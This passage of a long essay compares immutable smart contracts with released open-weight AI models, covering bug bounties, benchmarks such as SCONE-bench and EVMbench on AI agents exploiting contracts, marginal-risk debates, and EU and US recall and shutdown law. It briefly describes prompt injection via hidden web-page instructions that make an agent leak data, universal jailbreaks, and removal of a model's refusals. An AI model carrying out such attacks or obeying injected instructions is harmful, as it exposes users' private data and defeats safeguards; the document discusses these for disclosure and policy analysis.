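Even Wormhole's record payment was far below 10 percent of the money in the contract. The contract held $736 million at the time, according to PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted*, so the finder received the equivalent of about 1.4 percent.

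One reason is that a team can spend its own funds but has no legal authority to spend its users' deposits, as the security researcher samczsun points out in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*. Each deposit adds to the amount a thief could steal, but the security budget may not grow. Users rarely agree in advance to give up a tenth of their money, although they may accept that loss once a thief has taken everything and offers to return the rest.

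A reward that grows with deposits also gives someone who finds a flaw a reason to delay reporting it until the contract holds more money. samczsun would rather spend the money on yearly audits, which guarantee that experts look at the code. That seems right for a team that can afford only one, but an audit ends after a few weeks, and a bounty gives anyone who finds a flaw later a reason to report it.

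### What the payments have bought

Researchers had earned $143.1 million through the bug bounty platform Immunefi by the end of July 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reports that they received about $13.45 million for 837 valid flaws in the first half of the year, while thieves took roughly $972 million from the crypto industry.

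Most rewards are modest. Immunefi examined 593 programmes from January 2021 to February 2026 and found that the median payment for a critical flaw was $20,000. A few enormous payments raised the average to $114,355. The median theft in 2024 and 2025 was $2.2 million, or 110 times the median reward. Immunefi instead compares the $20,000 with a loss of about $25 million from a typical theft, but that figure is an average. A $20,000 reward is a very good bargain if the flaw would otherwise have led to a theft, though nobody knows how many of the reported flaws would have.

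Of the programmes that had run for at least five years, 93.9 percent had paid for a report of a critical flaw, compared with 61.4 percent of all programmes that had run for at least a year. Some of the later flaws came from new code, which an immutable contract never receives. But the figures suggest that people can keep finding serious flaws for years after a launch, when a team may already have given up its keys.

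### A flood of AI-written reports

AI has made it easier to find flaws and also to write worthless reports. Somebody has to check every report, including those that describe flaws that don't exist. The security company Sophos notes that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl software project, ended the project's cash rewards in January 2026 out of frustration with such reports. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

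Useful reports are increasing too. Immunefi's programmes confirmed and paid for 18 percent more reports in July 2026 than in June. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* warns that closing a bounty to avoid bad reports also removes a way to report flaws that every other defence missed. It recommends using AI to sort the reports, and perhaps making bad ones costly to submit. zkSecurity sells AI auditing tools, but its warning about closures is sound, particularly for a team that can still fix the flaws.

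### When nobody can repair the contract

Someone who finds a flaw in an immutable contract can warn its users or try to rescue their money. A public warning also reaches thieves, and depositors who miss it may lose everything. The finder could first contact the largest depositors privately, but many blockchain accounts have no known owner.

White hats are researchers who report flaws instead of exploiting them, or who rescue money by using a flaw to take it before a thief can and then returning it. zkSecurity reports that white hats rescued roughly $1.5 million this way from one system in 2026. A rescue looks exactly like a theft until the rescuer returns the money. The rescuer has to move quickly and take everything, because onlookers can learn from the first transaction how to take whatever is left.

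The Security Alliance (SEAL), which helps teams during attacks, offers an agreement called Safe Harbor to give legal protection to white hats, the hackers who step in to rescue money. It started the project after thieves drained more than $190 million from a service called Nomad over several hours, while white hats who could have helped held back because they lacked that protection. A team adopts the agreement before any attack and names the contracts it covers, the reward, and an address for rescued money. White hats must send the money there within 72 hours. Users agree through the website's terms of service, according to the lawyers Pettigrove and Bacina, who give an example reward of 10 percent of the rescued funds, up to $1 million. SEAL advises teams not to offer more for a rescue than for an ordinary bug report, so that nobody gains by starting an attack and then pretending to stop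 it.

Uniswap and Balancer are among the adopters, but the agreement covers rescuers only when an attack is under way or about to happen. SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* warns that anyone who acts earlier may be liable. This restriction makes sense for a contract that its owner can repair, because a private report is safer than a rescue. It is less helpful for an immutable contract, which is best rescued before any thief knows about the flaw. At Aztec Connect, the first thief needed only one transaction, so a rescuer who waited for the attack could at best have saved the roughly $88,000 stolen the next morning. An abandoned contract may also have nobody left to adopt the agreement or pay a reward.

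### Bounties for AI models

AI companies were slower to pay for flaws in their models' behaviour. The bounty OpenAI launched in 2023 excluded such flaws because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports.

OpenAI added a safety bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, hidden instructions in a web page that take over a user's AI agent and make it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It generally excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The top reward was $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn, compared with $100,000 in OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security flaws. In November, OpenAI raised the top security reward to as much as $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

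OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through separate, private programmes. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of its biology safety questions. Only vetted researchers could take part, and they had to keep their findings secret.

Anthropic ran a public challenge in February 2025 to test new filters on a hosted version of Claude. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and that four teams shared $55,000. One team found a universal jailbreak, a single method that passed every level of the challenge. Anthropic then offered a bounty on updated filters before deploying them publicly.

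OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss differed because the weights were already public. It opened on 5 August 2025, the day of the release, with a $500,000 prize fund, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Entrants looked for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. Turkmenportal, a regional news site, reports that OpenAI planned to give ten teams $50,000 each. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) notes that more than 5,900 people joined and sent in over 600 entries. Fifteen teams later presented their work at a public event, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a prizewinner writing as ndurner.

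One of the winning flaws also affected o4-mini, a hosted model that OpenAI could still defend for all users. If OpenAI had run the contest on a hosted version of gpt-oss before releasing the weights, it could have used the results to improve them or postpone the release. Because the contest came after the release, it mostly helped people who already had the model and developers working on later ones.

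### Should finders publish a flaw in released weights?

Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready works even when many people run their own copies of a program, if they want the fix. On 22 September 2026, a researcher privately reported a flaw in the software behind the XRP Ledger, a blockchain, that could have let someone create 184 times the existing supply of the ledger's currency. Ripple, the company that writes much of the software, released a fix three days later and announced the flaw on 9 October. *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the delay gave independent operators time to update. They had good reason to, because the flaw could have made their own coins nearly worthless.

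Some holders of an open-weight model also want its flaws fixed. Suppose a clinic uses one to read patients' emails, and a researcher finds that a cleverly worded email can make it reveal other patients' records. The clinic wants to know about the flaw, and it can add a filter or change models. The researcher should therefore tell the developer first, then companies that host the model or have built products on it, and publish only after they have had time to respond. Other developers may also need a private warning, since the same trick could work on their models.

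Keeping a flaw secret helps less when the flaw lets people misuse their own copies. A criminal with a private copy doesn't want to fix it, so delaying publication won't make that copy safer. Publishing a jailbreak may not add much danger, because anyone with the weights can already train the refusals away. The jailbreak could still help people who lack the skill or equipment for training, and it could work on hosted models whose operators haven't heard of it.

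Publicly disclosing a flaw has lasting benefits even if existing copies are never fixed. Developers can test their next model for it, defenders can prepare for the kind of misuse it allows, and a hospital can decide not to use the model. Researchers can provide most of these benefits by describing what the flaw does and how serious it is, without publishing a working method. A bounty that binds finders to permanent secrecy, as OpenAI's biology programme does, suits a hosted model better than an open-weight one, whose users may have to protect themselves.

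### Who pays when strangers bear the harm?

A contract's users can lose their own money, and its team suffers when they do. Immunefi found that among projects hit by a theft in 2024 or 2025, the median fall in token value was 61 percent within six months. The amount at risk is also public, so a team can calculate 10 percent of it.

No such figure exists for a model, and much of the harm may fall on people who never used it. Suppose a flaw in an open-weight model would cause strangers $50 million of harm but cost its developer only $1 million in lost business. The 10 percent rule suggests a $5 million bounty, though preventing the harm would be worth far more. The developer would have no commercial reason to pay more than $1 million, and might pay less if it expected nobody to trace the harm back to its model.

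Companies pay to prevent harm to others because their reputations and customers depend on it. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*), although its customers would have suffered much of the damage from the flaws those researchers found. OpenAI offered half a million dollars for finding flaws in gpt-oss, which is free to download. But Microsoft's customers can switch to a competitor, while the victim of a fraud carried out with a private copy of a model usually isn't a customer of the company that released it.

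Public bodies can pay on behalf of those victims. AISI, for example, ran a contest with the testing company Gray Swan to find flaws in AI agents, and the top ten entrants each won about $2,500 to $9,300. Public money makes particular sense for open-weight models because other developers, defenders and the public all benefit when someone reports a flaw, but none of them has much reason to pay for the report alone.

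Shared security is hard to fund even among people whose own money is at stake. In November 2026, two months into a fundraising round, three Security Alliance (SEAL) projects had received $206 towards a goal of $370,000, according to *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026). Donations rose to about $47,000 after a contributor complained publicly. SEAL has other backers, including the Ethereum Foundation and a security fund built on more than 75,000 ether left over from the DAO. In one week of November, its volunteers and staff worked on 85 cases with losses of more than $38 million, over a hundred times the three projects' fundraising goal.

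## Does the danger grow or shrink after release?

Many people trust an old contract more than a new one. The money in a contract gives thieves a reason to look for flaws, so if it has held millions of dollars for five years without being robbed, its code is probably sound. That argument works only as long as thieves don't become much better at finding flaws. AI is making them better, and nobody can repair an immutable contract in response. A released model's weights don't change by themselves either, but the tools, computing power and defences around them do.

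### What five quiet years prove

Suppose there is an even chance that a new contract has a serious flaw, and that thieves would find an existing flaw with a probability of 30 percent each year. After n years without a theft, the chance that the contract has a flaw is:

0.5 × 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.5 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.5)

After five years without a theft, the chance that the contract has a flaw is about 14 percent, and the risk of a theft in the coming year has fallen from 15 percent to about 4 percent. If new tools then raise the thieves' chance of finding an existing flaw to 90 percent, the risk for the sixth year jumps to 13 percent, almost what it was at launch, even though the contract hasn't changed.

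These numbers are invented, and they assume that thieves looked every year. Until recently, few thieves would have spent weeks on a contract that held little money, so years without a theft were never good evidence that such a contract was safe. According to DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, AI now does much of the tedious reading, so thieves search even contracts that might yield only a few hundred dollars.

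### Tests of AI as a thief

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic published in December 2025, measures how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each one, an agent gets the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to work. It succeeds if it ends up with at least 0.1 units more of the network's currency than it started with.

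Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulation. Training data for some models may have included accounts of these thefts, so the researchers separately counted 34 thefts that were too recent to have been included. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of those (56 percent), worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents could reproduce only 2 percent, worth about $5,000. The success rate measures skill better than the money does, because two contracts made up 92 percent of the total value.

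The researchers also tried Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found the same number of new flaws, two, worth $3,694 in all. Searching at random like this pays if:

chance of success × money taken > cost of one attempt

GPT-5 cost $1.22 per attempt and succeeded twice in 2,849 attempts, so each theft had to bring in about $1,740 to break even. The average theft brought in $1,847. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful theft fell by about 70 percent. If the cost per attempt fell by as much, the break-even point would drop to about $520, and many more contracts would be worth robbing. A developer can run the same search for $1.22 before launch and fix what it finds, but an immutable contract that is already in use can't be changed.

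Neither flaw was easy to report. The developers of one contract didn't answer, and an anonymous white hat saved the money while the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL. The researchers found no way to contact the other contract's developer. Four days after the agent found the flaw in that contract, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm published a second test, EVMbench, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, which agents have to find, repair or exploit to steal money. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 71.0 percent of the theft tasks, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one.

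OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training, and that at least four of the flaws don't work as described. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, avoided the first problem by using 22 real thefts that happened after the models were released. The best agent found 65 percent of the flaws, but none of the agents completed a theft.

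Later results were less reassuring. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, could carry out all 12. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on older thefts.

| Test | Theft task | Best result |
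|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February 2026 | Flaws from past audits | 71.0 percent |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 recent thefts | None in 110 attempts |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 recent thefts, up to eight attempts each | All 12, worth $35 million |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 past thefts, with the faulty function identified | 43.7 percent of the original thieves' profit, on average |

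The tests differ in difficulty as well as in the models used. Agents in SCONE-bench start with a million units of currency, whereas Peng and colleagues made their agents gather the tokens they needed. But Mythos Preview was the only model to solve all 12 cases in the May test, so better models account for at least some of the progress.

Repairing a smart contract is harder than stealing from it. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 succeeded at theft in 43.7 percent of cases but produced a working repair in only 23.4 percent. About half of its repairs stopped the attack, but many of those also broke ordinary transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 percent of the attacks but left the contract usable in only 1.1 percent of cases. Even a perfect repair has to be installed, and only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts in the full collection were behind upgrade proxies, which allow a contract's code to be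 replaced.

Thieves don't need a hosted model for this either. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6 percent on theft at $0.37 per case, compared with $2.39 per case for GPT-5.5.

### Are thieves already using AI on old contracts?

In early 2026, a thief took about $26 million from Truebit through a pricing flaw in a contract more than five years old. Its developers had compiled it with Solidity 0.6.10, which lacks the automatic protection against arithmetic errors found in newer versions. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn told DL News that AI makes this kind of target more attractive. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 both reproduced the theft in simulation, which shows that AI can do it but not that the thief used AI. The June thefts from Aztec's abandoned contracts also exploited old code, and it is likewise unclear whether they involved AI.

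Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security firm, reports seeing identical attacks on many contracts at once, and thieves probing thousands within minutes. Ajayi calls this "consistent with AI-driven automation", but an ordinary script could do much of it. The evidence that attackers use AI is stronger outside crypto. According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

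Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, calls all decentralised finance (financial services run by smart contracts) unsafe. Gerrit Hall, whose company Firepan sells contract security, similarly told DL News that "everybody should stop using DeFi". The investor Haseeb Qureshi disagrees and points to monthly losses, which should have soared if AI had made most contracts easy to rob. The Block's figures for the whole crypto industry show no such surge in the first seven months of 2026. Thieves took about $162 million a month from January to June and $110 million in July. More than half of the January to June total came from Drift and KelpDAO, where the thieves did not need to find an obscure mistake in old code.

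Qureshi presents good evidence against the claim that AI has already overwhelmed decentralised finance. That evidence is a weaker guide to next year, since a thief can use a better model on the same old contract. Aráoz's "all" also seems too strong, because it groups abandoned contracts with WETH, whose code is short, heavily studied and partly covered by proofs. But Aráoz's advice is safer for someone with savings in an old, complicated contract that nobody can pause.

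### What makes the same weights more dangerous

People can sometimes do more with a model a few months after its release than its developer found in careful testing. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes an experiment in which less than $36 of computing improved an agent's performance on practice hacking challenges by more than 40 percent. Some of the methods trained the model further, but others changed only its instructions or how it divided up the work.

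Cheaper computing has a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research that rates models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. It is a hosted model, but an open-weight model would probably benefit from more tokens too. If computing became five times cheaper, someone with a private copy could go from two million tokens to ten million without spending more.

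People can also train the model further and share the result. GLM-5.3 shows how much this can add. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later, with more than twice the score on ExploitBench. According to a Z.AI announcement that noze quotes, the two models have the same base and "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pre-training. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's resources, but anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its abilities in June would have underestimated what a skilled team could make from it by August.

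For reasons like these, Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison at the time of release isn't enough to determine how much harm may follow. They want developers to decide in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation, which would help hosting companies and defenders even after release.

### What makes them less dangerous

Defenders can fix the weaknesses that a model can exploit. Once Firefox's developers fix a flaw and a user installs the update, a model can no longer use that flaw against that user. Nobody can patch a flaw in an immutable contract, so an old model stays just as useful for attacking it.

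Publishing a security fix can briefly increase the danger to users who haven't received it yet. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Developers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

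Newer models can also make an old one redundant. GPT-2 can still write fake news as well as it could in 2019, but anyone who wants fake news now has much better tools, so GPT-2 now adds almost no harm.

### Marginal risk and its critics

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper on open models made this added harm, the marginal risk, central to the debate:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

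The danger can be large or small. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the paper's six steps for assessing it. This section applies them to the danger that thieves will use a new open-weight model to rob old contracts.

| Step | Applied to old contracts |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Thieves search old code for flaws and steal deposits |
| Assess the risk without open models | Thieves can read the code themselves or try to misuse hosted models |
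| Assess existing defences | Some teams can pause or upgrade, but nobody can repair an immutable contract |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The model finds more flaws, costs less, or avoids an operator's monitoring |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Owners can scan and repair upgradeable contracts, and depositors can leave others |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody knows how many thieves a hosted model's operator would have stopped |

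The comparison prevents a developer from withholding something useful when doing so would protect nobody. But when the baseline includes every model already released, small additions can accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their gpt-oss study. If each of 20 releases adds 5 percent to the danger that existed before it, the danger ends up about 2.7 times as high:

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says companies or regulators should first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the latest AI or with a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. It recommends that they state which comparison they use.

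Competition adds to the problem. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that one company's lower standards could lead many others to lower theirs. It also points out that copying a rival can increase the total risk, because accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as a model gains users. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and argues that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks.

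Despite these objections, marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether withholding one model would protect anyone. It cannot show whether the total danger is acceptable, so developers also need a limit that stays the same whatever competitors publish. Both tests are hard to apply at present. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

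### How long do defenders have?

Closed models have usually reached new levels of hacking ability first, so the time before an open-weight model catches up roughly measures how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and others at expert level. In the other, the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One such attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models, and Epoch AI has since rated GLM-5.3.

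| Estimate | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on separate tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models' hacking ability | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is higher than most of the others, but the methods differ too much to show that the gap is growing. Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at four months in May, so open models may be further behind in hacking than in other fields. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, which makes all the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-guarded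 company.

A model's price matters as well as its ability. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A few months' warning is useful only to people who can get the better model and act on what it finds. A software company can look for flaws in its own products and patch them, and the team behind an upgradeable contract can do the same. Depositors in an immutable contract can use the time to withdraw. If the depositors have lost interest and the developer has vanished, the warning may achieve nothing.

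The warning time may also be shorter than these figures suggest, because criminals can try to misuse hosted models before an open model matches them. Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was brief. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within about a month GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic's Cheng and colleagues expected models that capable to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

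Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious people. That may be true in the long run, but a delay is still useful. Each flaw that defenders found through Project Glasswing and developers repair before an equivalent open model appears is one fewer for that model's users to exploit.

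### When is it over?

A contract's direct exposure ends once its money has been withdrawn or stolen and users have canceled any permission they gave it to take tokens from their accounts. Nobody can stop a careless person from sending it more money later, but the balance and the permissions are public, so anyone can check whether much is still at risk.

Released weights have no balance that can fall to zero, and nobody can count the private copies. The risk a model adds can still fade, as GPT-2's did, once better models are just as easy to get. That depends on developers publishing better models, which may itself be dangerous. If they stopped, the last strong release would remain the best model a criminal could run in private, and people could keep improving it.

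## What does the law ask of software that cannot be recalled?

Product safety law usually assumes that somebody can still fix or withdraw a product after it is sold. If a car's brakes are faulty, a regulator can order a recall, and the manufacturer can find most of the owners. Legislators have written similar powers into rules for smart contracts and AI models, but there may be nobody who can carry out an order to stop an immutable contract or recall published weights. Where nobody can, lawmakers have to set conditions before release or regulate the people who use the software afterwards.

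### A stop switch required by law

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023). Article 36 covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Suppose a tractor maker sells daily sensor readings to an insurer, and a smart contract pays for each batch as it arrives. If a broken sensor sends nonsense, the contract will keep paying until someone stops it.

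Article 36, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII* reproduces in full, therefore requires such a contract to include "internal functions which can reset or instruct the contract to stop". The contract must also withstand errors and tampering, control who has access, match the terms of the agreement, and allow its records and code to be archived. These duties fall on the vendor or, if there is none, on whoever deploys such contracts for others as a business. Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act for smart contract operators?* explains that vendors assess their own contracts and sign a declaration of conformity, and that national authorities enforce the rules.

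A pause function could meet the stopping requirement. Developers cannot add one to an immutable contract after deployment, so they have to comply beforehand. The requirement does not apply to WETH or Aztec Connect, which hold money and don't carry out data-sharing agreements. According to an explanatory note to the Act, stopping a contract implies the consent of both parties. A multisig that needs both signatures would prevent the tractor maker from stopping the contract alone to escape a bad deal, but it would also let either side block an urgent stop.

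The EU may soon drop the requirement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that merges several data laws. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that few companies use smart contracts to share data and that terms such as "robustness" had no agreed definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft circulated to member governments in May, kept the deletion and added the reason that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains built on immutable ledgers.

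That reason is weaker than the others. Ethereum's ledger is immutable, but many contracts on it have a pause switch. The requirement conflicts only with contracts that nobody controls.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, after which the two will negotiate. Article 36 remains law until they pass a final text.

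### Can a government sanction a contract that nobody controls?

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pool many people's deposits, so each depositor can withdraw to a new address without a public link to the old one. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued, lost in the district court and appealed, according to Morgan Lewis (2024).

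In November 2024, the appeals court ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the government to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. As the law firm BCLP explains, Tornado Cash's developers had irrevocably given up control of the contracts, so nobody could exclude anyone else from using them. The court concluded that the contracts were therefore not property. The Fifth Circuit (2024) called OFAC's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" but left it to Congress to update a law from the 1970s. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

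The ruling protects the code much better than it protects the developers. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, it largely preserved the Justice Department's power to investigate and prosecute. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

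The court's reasoning may also not cover a contract that someone still controls. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who add an upgrade proxy may bring their contracts back within OFAC's authority. An admin key that helps a developer comply with Article 36 in Europe could therefore expose the contract to sanctions in the United States.

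*Van Loon* would be a poor guide to published weights. Each holder controls a copy and can refuse to share it, so a copy looks much more like ordinary property than Tornado Cash's contracts do. The government could also sanction the company that made a model, which would make it risky for American businesses to deal with that company, but the copies they already had would still work.

### The EU's power to recall a model

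Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026. Amendments adopted that June left the Act's governance framework intact, according to the business association EACCNY.

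The Act exempts developers from supplying technical documentation if they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models, open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

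The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. According to an explanatory note, this early warning is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out once the weights are public.

The Act defines recall for an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, but not for a model. Recalling a system means taking any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition applied to a model, a developer could perhaps comply by making a serious attempt, even if many copies survived. How much the recall achieved would depend on where the copies were.

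| Where the copy is | Who can stop it | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service or download page | The developer | The Commission can request a withdrawal or recall |
| Another download site | The site | Article 93 puts no duty on the site |
| A product sold in the EU | The company that supplies it | A national authority can order a withdrawal or recall if the product is dangerous |
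| A private computer | Its owner | The developer can only ask the owner to delete it |

Modified versions are also difficult to regulate. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the person who does it usually has no provider's duties for the Commission to enforce. The original developer has no control over the altered copy.

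### California's shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version of the bill alarmed open-source developers, who feared liability for copies they could not reach. The final version limited the shutdown requirement to training and to the copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

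A company that published its weights could therefore have met the shutdown duty by switching off its own servers, while everyone else's copies kept running. That was the only fair way to write the duty, since the company could not shut down those copies, but it gave the public little protection from a released model. A separate provision would have barred developers from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. For open weights, that decision before release would have mattered far more than the shutdown duty.

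The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were training or running such models. This would have covered some copies outside the developer's control, but not those on smaller or foreign machines.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, a narrower law that California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

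### American export controls

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can stop a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

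If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same letter would have had little effect. But the order also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, which is one reason people want models that no supplier can withdraw.

American export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that is already public. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration controlled the export of some closed models' weights but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration later abandoned the rule. To control open models, the government would have to treat publishing them as an export. One objection, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, is that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

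Controls on American exports don't affect models that Chinese companies publish. Tech Policy Press reports that in the summer of 2026 some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models because they believed Chinese developers had trained them on the output of American ones. In September, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) noted that the Treasury Secretary had said sanctions were "on the table". More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

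On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead. Such a ban is more practical than a recall because the government can tell its contractors what to use without finding every copy. It would protect the contractors' systems, but not people harmed by someone who misuses a Chinese model at home.

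The proposal to support American models also answers an objection to a broader ban. In August an article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

### Are weights speech?

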